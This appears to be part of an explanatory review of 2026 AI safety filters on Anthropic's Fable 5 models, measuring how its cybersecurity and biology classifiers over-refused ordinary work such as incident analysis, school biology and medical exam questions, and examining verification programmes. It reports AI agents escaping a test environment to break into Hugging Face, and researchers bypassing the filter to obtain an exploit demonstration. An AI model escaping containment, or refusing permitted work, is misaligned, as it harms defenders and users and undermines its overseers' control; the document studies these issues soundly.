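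Real defenders have also run into refusals from 2026 models. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

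Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. One company's experience isn't enough to estimate a refusal rate, but it suggests that a model that refuses no harmless test questions may still refuse to help during a real attack, when the defender's evidence is the attacker's own code.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, though it stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. The drawback of running a model locally, as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out, is that it removes the provider's filter altogether. The same review calls a user's statement of authorisation useful but "not independent proof of role". It favours credentials that come from someone other than the user, expire after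 a set time and can be revoked.

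## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and access for verified professionals

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone. Fable 5 has a filter that blocks most offensive security work, including work that professionals do legally every day. The filter initially treated all users alike, but Anthropic has since loosened it in places and expanded a programme for security professionals whose identity and work it has checked.

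### Why Anthropic filters Fable 5

The model is unusually good at attacking software. In April, Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of the Project Glasswing programme. It said then that it hoped to offer the same abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

Tests of the later Mythos 5.1 illustrate Anthropic's concern. The company gave the model known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked it to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these figures don't show how often either model could break into an ordinary browser.

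An attacker also has to find out what is on a network, break in, and move from one machine to the next. Mythos-class models are good at these steps too, so Anthropic designed the filter to cover offensive work in general. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on such tasks without trying to evade the filter, and the model made no progress on any of them.

### How the filter decides

Fable 5 launched with the same two-stage design as Fable 5.1, according to the security news site SC Media. A probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic, and a separate language model checks whatever the probe flags. The probe takes little extra compute because the model computes those activations anyway.

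Anthropic trained the second stage on examples of harmful exchanges, along with variations that imitated attempts to get past the filter. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible. An agent running an authorised penetration test would produce a record very similar to those of the harmful tasks.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. This is awkward for defenders, whose files often contain an attacker's code. In Anthropic's description, neither of the filter's two stages receives information about who the user is or who owns the computers involved.

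### Four tiers of security work

Anthropic sorts security work into four tiers and trains the filter to tell them apart.

| Tier | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, evading antivirus software | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, trying common passwords on many accounts, testing industrial control systems | Blocked |
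| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Many requests allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to an attack, taking malware apart | Allowed, except for errors |

Anthropic prohibits the first tier because it thinks this work helps attackers far more than defenders. It doesn't make that argument about the second tier, which it describes as part of security professionals' daily work. A tester hired by a bank and a criminal trying to rob it will both look for an unexpected way in, give themselves more privileges and move to other machines. The test is useful only if it resembles a real attack, so even a perfect analysis of the content wouldn't let a filter separate the two. The difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it. Anthropic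 says it expects to block this tier until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

The second tier includes the password sprayer that a student wanted for a cyber defence competition. Campbell and colleagues counted refusing that student as a mistake, but the same refusal would follow Fable 5's policy.

Searching for flaws was harder to classify, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic first divided this work by difficulty. Fable 5 could look for flaws that other widely available models could find, but not for those that only a Mythos-class model or a top expert would spot. Allowing the easier searches made sense, because an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could run them on another model. But the rule limited Fable 5 to the searches for which defenders needed it least. It must also have been difficult to apply, because the filter has to decide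 while the model is working, before anyone knows how hard the flaw is to find.

### The safety margin and the fallback to Opus 4.8

Fable 5's filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin, which consists of ordinary people's legitimate requests, also limits the damage when somebody finds a small gap in the filter. They will probably reach only the requests just inside the boundary, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

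On Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the app notifies the user of the switch. This is much better than an error message. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the riskiest requests, so the fallback is safe partly because its answers are worse. The filter blocked Fable 5.1 so consistently on cybersecurity tests that Anthropic considers its performance on such tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which may block the request again.

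One block can affect the rest of a conversation. The app stays on Opus after a switch, and a user who changes back to Fable may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable don't get the fallback until they set it up. Until then, a blocked request ends with a code giving the reason, so an unattended agent could stop halfway through a job, as Claude Code did when it tried to write out the GPLv3.

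Anthropic's billing rules imply that the filter had a higher false-positive rate for offensive cybersecurity than for the other three subjects it lists as triggering a fallback, which are biology, attempts to copy the model, and some work on developing AI. Anthropic says those three had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, and it charges for requests about them even if the filter blocks them before an answer begins. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. The rules don't give the rates, but Anthropic also tells people who use Fable for routine security tasks to expect "high fallback rates".

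### From the launch to Fable 5.2

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cybersecurity. The average is also over all users, most of whom presumably do no security work. If 3% of sessions were about security and the filter interrupted all of them, the total could still be under 5%.

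The figure is therefore compatible with the complaints security researchers soon made. The French programming site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that the filter often blocked harmless prompts and that simple tasks such as analysing code triggered it. Some critics thought this made the model unusable for them. The site described the filter as based on keywords. Anthropic doesn't describe it that way, but a filter that reacts to a request's subject may well look like a keyword list to the person it blocks.

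*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a tester who didn't notice the switch would have reported Opus 4.8's results as Fable 5's. The cybersecurity filter may not have caused all of these refusals and fallbacks.

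Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filter and gotten the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the US nationals the order did not require it to restrict.

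Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work within the safety margin. It still trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and announced it on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

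Anthropic had a strong incentive to accept blocking some legitimate work. Its two newest models had gone offline for nearly three weeks because of a gap in safeguards that, by Anthropic's account, exposed no special ability. Wrongly blocking programmers who are fixing bugs leads only to complaints and perhaps some lost customers. A company facing such unequal penalties will tend to make its filter too strict, even if it wants to be fair to defenders.

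When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems in July, commercial models, reportedly including Fable, refused to help. This was a more serious problem for defenders than interrupted debugging. Anthropic's tiers list responding to an attack and analysing logs as benign, so any block on that work was an error under its own policy.

Fable 5.1, which followed in September, has a looser rule. It may search for flaws in source code but still not in compiled binaries, which Anthropic associates with attackers who lack the source. The type of code, which a filter can detect, serves as a rough substitute for the user's authority to search it. But this rule can let attackers through and block legitimate users. An attacker can read the source code of an open-source program, while a hospital that wants to check a supplier's software may have only the binary.

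Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer defensive coding sessions than Fable 5, but most dual-use questions probably still went unanswered. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, ran an automated attacker that tried to get information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker got useful answers to two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Anthropic presents this result as evidence that the filter resists attack, and it is good evidence of that. But the other 98 dual-use queries, which are the kind defenders may need to ask, got no useful answer. Honest defenders might do somewhat better, since the attacker's attempts to evade the filter could themselves have triggered it.

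Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing, it had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). That percentage doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are wrong. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic may be keeping the older model for security work because it is weaker at attacks.

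### What the Cyber Verification Program checks and unlocks

Trusted access supplies some of the information that the filter lacks. In October Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Members use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity safeguards, but the biology safeguards stay in place. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

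| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
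| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

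Members must also protect their accounts. Organisations with Red Team Access need background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. These requirements are sensible because an attacker who stole a verified account would also get its looser safeguards.

These checks establish who the users are much better than a typed claim does, but they show less about whether a user has permission for a particular job. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its rules don't mention checking each approval. Instead, it normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters.

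Defense Access, the lowest level, covers some work that shouldn't need permission. Responding to attacks and analysing malware are among the main things it offers, but both are also on Anthropic's list of benign uses, which the filter is supposed to allow for everyone. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the company's classifiers might interrupt malware analysis for people outside the programme. Some defenders are therefore verifying their identity to get round the filter's mistakes. Anthropic says that even approved members may have permitted work blocked.

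### Who is left out

Freelance penetration testers are the clearest case, because individuals can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing, however well qualified they are. Bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, face a similar limit. They can join as individuals and use Claude to confirm a flaw, but they need the next level of access to develop an exploit. A freelancer could apply through a company, but a new company without an accreditation or a public credit would have to wait a year and find a second certified tester.

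By default, the programme covers only work on an organisation's own systems, but established testing firms work mostly on their customers' systems. These firms need a second approval for each service they sell, and they may give customers only finished results that their staff have reviewed. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic may also turn an organisation away because of where it operates or whom it serves. It considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about misuse, but an honest defender may be refused because of its location, which it can do little to change.

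The programme excludes the free plan, so even students on a defending team would need to pay for an account or have their university apply. Two days is quick for a review but a long time for a company whose network is already under attack. Companies therefore need to join before they are attacked, much as Hugging Face advised defenders to have their own model ready.

### Limiting the output instead of the user

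Anthropic also lets defenders use the stronger model without checking each of them. Since August, Claude Security, a tool for its Enterprise customers, has used Mythos models to scan code. The user chooses a code repository and receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot give Mythos instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it.

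Users can ask the tool only for flaws and patches, not exploits, so Anthropic has less need to know why they are using it. The same limit makes the tool useless for a penetration test. The tool is also unavailable to people without an Enterprise plan, although Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI similarly combined fallback and verification for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. Its classifiers screened for suspicious security activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate invitation-only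 programme.

OpenAI's checks at that time applied mainly to accounts, so a developer whose security work looked suspicious could lose access to the stronger model for other work too, until they verified their identity. OpenAI recognised that verification wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. That would spare a developer's unrelated work, but the classification would again depend on the request alone. OpenAI wanted very few users to need the programme, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that its generally available models "block most cyber work" and directs professionals to apply for access.

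### Filtered access or no access

Anthropic's best defence of the filter is that the realistic alternative in June was no general release. Only selected organisations had been able to use Mythos Preview. With the filter, everyone got Fable 5 for most other work and kept Opus 4.8 for security, so on this view penetration testers lost nothing when Fable 5 came out.

After the suspension in June, about 100 security leaders called on the US government to reverse its ban, as Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with GLM-5.2. Their letter suggests that security teams found Fable 5 useful despite its filter, though they were objecting to the loss of the whole model and not endorsing the filter.

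A narrower filter was also possible, though perhaps not by June. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly as well as safely. If Fable 5.2 really has 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and equally strong protection, most of the blocks on Fable 5.1 weren't needed for safety. Anthropic may have needed the months after launch to find out which blocks were unnecessary. Since the launch, it has kept Fable's traffic for 30 days at a time, partly to identify false positives. The defence therefore justifies using a crude filter at launch much better than it justifies keeping the same filter today.

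Having the same tools as before is also less reassuring when other people's tools are improving. Pogorelec reported that, in a test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them again, while Opus 5.5 without its safeguards found 81.3%. A security firm that Anthropic doesn't name found that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Since Fable 5.1, ordinary users have been able to search source code with the stronger model, so they now mainly lack help with binaries, exploits and penetration tests.

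The safety those remaining blocks provide depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without a provider's filter. Anthropic's original rule for Fable 5 allowed a search for flaws if other widely available models could perform it. If Anthropic applied the same rule to penetration testing, it would have to lift the blocks as open-weight models caught up, even for people whose authority it still couldn't check.

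## Claude Fable 5's biology filter and medical questions

Fable 5 has a separate filter for biology and chemistry, which was at first much broader than its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic meant to allow routine security work from the start, but it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. This affected many people who weren't researchers, such as those asking about a blood test or a school biology exam.

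### Why biology is hard to sort

It is often hard to tell good uses of biology from bad ones, and Anthropic gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know that good and bad uses are hard to tell apart and make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

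Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one of its tests, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into patients' cells. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, though Anthropic hadn't trained them for it. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls far short of showing that the models could design a weapon.

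Anthropic also says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Outsiders have had little chance to check such findings. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's later assessment of chemical and biological (CB) risks, objects that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic let third parties examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for some other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of its CB risks. The critique recommends giving the model more computing power during the tests, or justifying the current amount. This suggests that the tests may have understated what the model can do, and the critique doesn't argue that the danger is exaggerated.

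Anthropic chose to block Fable 5 from answering nearly all biology questions and pass them to Opus 4.8, expecting many false positives. The alternative was to delay Fable 5 until it had a more precise filter, which Anthropic thinks would have taken weeks or months.

### A probe with 120 exam questions

In June a pseudonymous tester measured how far the block reached. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes putting 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code. The questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, came from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for testing AI models. The prompt asked only for the letter of the right answer.

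| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's filter blocked 43, or 36%, but that rate depends on which subjects the tester picked. It would have been 100% on high-school biology alone and 0% on philosophy alone. The rates for each subject are more useful, though with only 15 questions per subject they are rough estimates.

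The blocked questions included ones about natural selection in giraffes, what infrared spectroscopy reveals about organic molecules, which senses detect chemicals, and how long muscles take to restore an energy reserve after intense exercise. The answers are in ordinary textbooks. The filter blocked more of the high-school biology questions than of the virology questions. The gap of four questions may be chance, but the filter clearly wasn't treating schoolwork as safer than virology.

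The cybersecurity filter let through every question on computer security, probably because Anthropic designed it to block help with carrying out attacks, not textbook knowledge. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests.

Each blocked question in the probe returned an error message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Anthropic now lists Claude Code among the apps that switch to an Opus model automatically, but no Opus model answered these questions in the probe. A student asking about giraffes would have received an unfounded warning and no help.

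### Medical exams and rare diseases

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 6,845 questions from eight collections. The researchers connected to the model directly, as a developer would, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Material | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
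| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Medical research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams | 400 | 8.0% |
| SLAKE | Medical scans | 250 | 0% |
| VQA-RAD | Medical scans | 179 | 0% |

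The researchers also tested Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5. None of these refused more than 0.4% of the questions on any of the four text benchmarks.

Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals counted as errors, much worse than the other three models, which scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. When refusals were left out, it scored 96.6%, slightly better than all three. Vals AI found a larger gap on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused.

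In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 would normally have answered the blocked questions, so neither MedQA figure reflects what a user there would have experienced. The paper's numbers allow a rough estimate of the score with that fallback. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and getting 36 wrong. All three other models answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly, so Opus 4.8 must have been right on at least 179 of the refused ones, which would bring the combined score to at least 93.8%. The filter would therefore probably have made little difference to a medical student using the app for this exam, while a developer who hadn't set up a fallback would have received no answer to more than one question in six.

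Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models wherever it answers. That is a bit generous, because they compare its score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on all the questions. The difference hardly matters for MedQA, where the other models found most of the refused questions easy. But on the text version of MedXpertQA, only 13% of Fable 5's misses were questions that all the other models got right. If its refusals fell on harder questions, leaving them out would raise its score. Scoring every model on only the questions Fable 5 answered would settle this.

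Fable 5 refused mostly basic science questions on MedQA. The first part of the US licensing exam, Step 1, covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, while later parts are more about treating patients. Step 1 supplied 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones, so Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. The figures for the image version of MedXpertQA imply nearly the same split, 29% and 4%. A filter that reacts to biology as a subject would probably produce this pattern, since a question about how a receptor works looks more like research than a question about which test to order for a patient.

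RareBench is an exception to the pattern. Its questions list a patient's symptoms and ask for the ten most likely diseases, which is clinical work, yet Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122. The original prompt told the model that it was a "clinical decision support system" assisting a specialist. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that this wording might be triggering the filter, so they sent the refused cases again with a plain request for the most likely diagnoses. Rewording helped little at most, as Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115. They didn't retry the original prompt for comparison, so some of the 104 newly answered cases might have been answered with it too.

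In the rerun, the refusal rate varied by case collection. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the 624 cases in the RAMEDIS collection, 48.8% of the 82 in HMS, and about 85% in each of two others. (The paper presents these as rates under the original prompt, but the refusals they imply add up to the rerun's total of 1,011.) The RAMEDIS cases that the researchers read were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, which many countries test for in every newborn. The HMS cases that Fable 5 answered were nearly all adult autoimmune diseases, such as lupus.

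It isn't clear why the filter was so much stricter with the metabolic disorders. Their symptom lists may include more biochemistry, which could make them look more like laboratory work. Chance probably played a part too. Of the three cases in one collection of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, Fable 5 answered two and refused the third. The researchers sent each question only once, so they couldn't measure how often the result would change if the same case were sent again.

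### The missing fallbacks

Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.8 would answer blocked requests, but all 1,945 refusals in Okonkwo and colleagues' study came back under Fable 5's name. This puzzled them, and they took it as evidence that the refusals didn't work as Anthropic had documented.

A simpler explanation is that the study didn't use the fallback, which developers have to set up themselves. In the June version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic already told them to name a fallback model in the request. The study describes sending each model a single message and doesn't mention this setting. Without it, a refusal under Fable 5's name is the expected result.

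They also found that 39 of the 305 refused answers on the text version of MedXpertQA contained substantial clinical reasoning. Anthropic documents this behaviour too, in the current version of *Refusals and fallback*, which explains that the filter can stop an answer partway through and advises developers to discard the unfinished text.

The paper also argues that routine diagnoses lie well outside the filter's stated scope, which it illustrates with Anthropic's example of the viral shell. But the same launch announcement says that Fable 5 would fall back on "most requests related to biology and chemistry", a description that fits a case of phenylketonuria. If anything, the filter was more lenient than announced, since it let through more than four in five of the licensing exam questions. The study's results are therefore better evidence against the breadth of Anthropic's policy than against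 its account of how the filter works. Anthropic's system now labels each refusal with a policy area, such as "bio", so anyone repeating the study could confirm which filter caused each refusal.

### The August repair

According to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, the blocks became a running joke over the summer, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on 6 August in its own apps and for developers who connect directly. Customers who use Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

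The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules that separates allowed from blocked content. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe in detail which benign uses are allowed, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%.

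People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now get an answer from Fable 5 much more often, and Anthropic also promised doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Anthropic got most of the improvement by describing harmless content more carefully. The repair didn't depend on knowing who was asking, since the content of a question about giraffes, for example, is enough to show that it's safe. This implies that the original filter didn't use a lot of the information already in the questions.

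Under Anthropic's revised rules, roughly 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary, assuming the company tested both versions on similar traffic. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figures for how many each version misses. Both outside measurements predate the repair, so rerunning the same questions would be a quick way to check it. If the new classifier works as described, it should let through the RareBench cases and nearly all of the high-school biology questions.

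### What the filter still blocks

Fable 5 still passes dual-use biology questions to Opus 5. Anthropic lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the dual-use subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.2, adds drug design and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. The filter keeps a safety margin.

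The boundary between medicine and toxicology isn't obvious. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know what dose of a drug is dangerous and how it damages the liver, and a poisoner could ask for the same information in the same words. The repair was supposed to help with clinical questions like this one, but this is also a question about toxicology, which the filter still covers.

Blocks on dual-use research are intended, so they don't count as false positives. For example, the count doesn't include a chemist who wants help with a new antibiotic and gets Opus 5 instead. This helps explain why Anthropic could list biology among the categories with the fewest false positives in September.

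The loss to such a researcher is hard to measure. At the launch, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong drug candidates. In August it published further protein designs made with Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its most capable model blocked life-science research tasks. Outside scientists couldn't use Fable 5 for similar work.

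The gap between the models themselves appears smaller in more recent results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. But the company tested Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, and the version on general sale has its own biology filter, which may now matter more to protein designers than the difference in ability.

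### Access for vetted life scientists

Anthropic promised in June that "in the coming weeks" some biomedical researchers would be able to use its strongest model without the biology and chemistry filter. It did not enrol the first participants until late August, in a programme it was developing with the US government. In the same announcement, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models.

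The scheme is now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. As in the cybersecurity programme, the company relaxes the filter only in the field for which it has checked the user, so an approved virologist is still blocked from getting help with hacking.

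OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its mainline models. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a verifiable identity, proof of affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution may use the models only for the work in its approved application, which can include vaccine development, clinical and public-health work, and supervised teaching. It must also name someone to oversee access and watch for misuse by insiders, and report suspected unauthorised use to OpenAI within 24 hours. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

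OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they want to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse anything associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

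Biology may suit this approach better than cybersecurity does. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system modelled on banks' identity checks against money laundering, and notes that research institutions already vet their staff and review experiments for safety and ethics. An AI company can rely partly on those reviews, whereas a penetration tester may have nothing comparable beyond a contract with a client. The paper also argues that a company needs both identity checks and monitoring. Identity checks alone will miss a verified scientist who gradually turns to misuse, and monitoring alone may detect the misuse without showing who is responsible.

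These checks are weakest against the attackers Anthropic describes as most capable. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can apply through a real institute with real scientists, so a company has good reason to keep monitoring approved users and leave the blocks on weapons in place.

They also exclude people without institutional backing. An independent researcher may have the training but no biosafety committee, and OpenAI's form requires an organisation with formal procedures for misconduct and insider threats. A university could apply on behalf of its students, since supervised education is an approved use. A patient has no credentials to offer, so whether they get an answer depends on how well the filter can judge the question itself.

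### A possible catastrophe against everyday costs

Anthropic defends its broad filter by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas most wrong blocks lead to a somewhat weaker answer. Suppose blocking a million harmless questions lowered the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 10,000. That would save ten lives on average. Many people would accept a million slightly worse answers in exchange, unless some of those answers also led to deaths.

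These numbers are invented, and the reduction in risk can't be the same for every question. Blocking a question about giraffes doesn't make an attack less likely, because the answer is in any school textbook and Opus 4.8 will give it anyway. Attackers may split dangerous projects into innocent-looking questions, which is a good reason to block questions near the dangerous steps, but not introductory biology, since an attacker could take the easy parts to a weaker model and would need Fable 5 only for the hard ones.

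Anthropic's better argument is that replacing the filter would have taken time. In June its classifier couldn't reliably separate schoolbook biology from dangerous research, and building a new one would have delayed the model for everybody. The broad filter lasted about eight weeks, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly three of them. People who asked medical questions in Anthropic's apps could still get answers from Opus 4.8, which did almost as well on the licensing exam. The disruption was tolerable for a short period, though Anthropic could have reduced it by making the fallback automatic for developers too, so that a hospital's software would return an answer from the older model instead of a blank.

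The filter's effect on patients is most troubling for rare diseases. Opus 4.8 ranked the right disease first in only 27.4% of the RareBench cases, so a better model could make a real difference. Fable 5 ranked it first in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered in the rerun, but those may have been easier than the rest. Because the filter blocked nearly all the other cases, nobody outside Anthropic could find out how many more diagnoses Fable 5 would have got right.

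The case for the remaining blocks is stronger, because virology and molecular design are the subjects where Fable 5 could help attackers most, though it could also help scientists most there. If Mythos-class models really speed up parts of drug design tenfold, withholding them from competent researchers may delay treatments and lead to deaths too, although no one will be able to identify the victims. Anthropic can reduce that harm without opening the model to everyone by approving more laboratories, and it could publish how many have applied, how many it has accepted and how long they waited.

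## How much context a safeguard needs

How much context a safeguard needs depends on which fact is missing from the request and whether that fact would change the decision. Anthropic fixed most of Fable 5's mistakes on school biology without learning anything about who was asking. It couldn't have done the same for penetration testing, because it can't tell from a request whether the client gave permission.

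### Where the missing fact could come from

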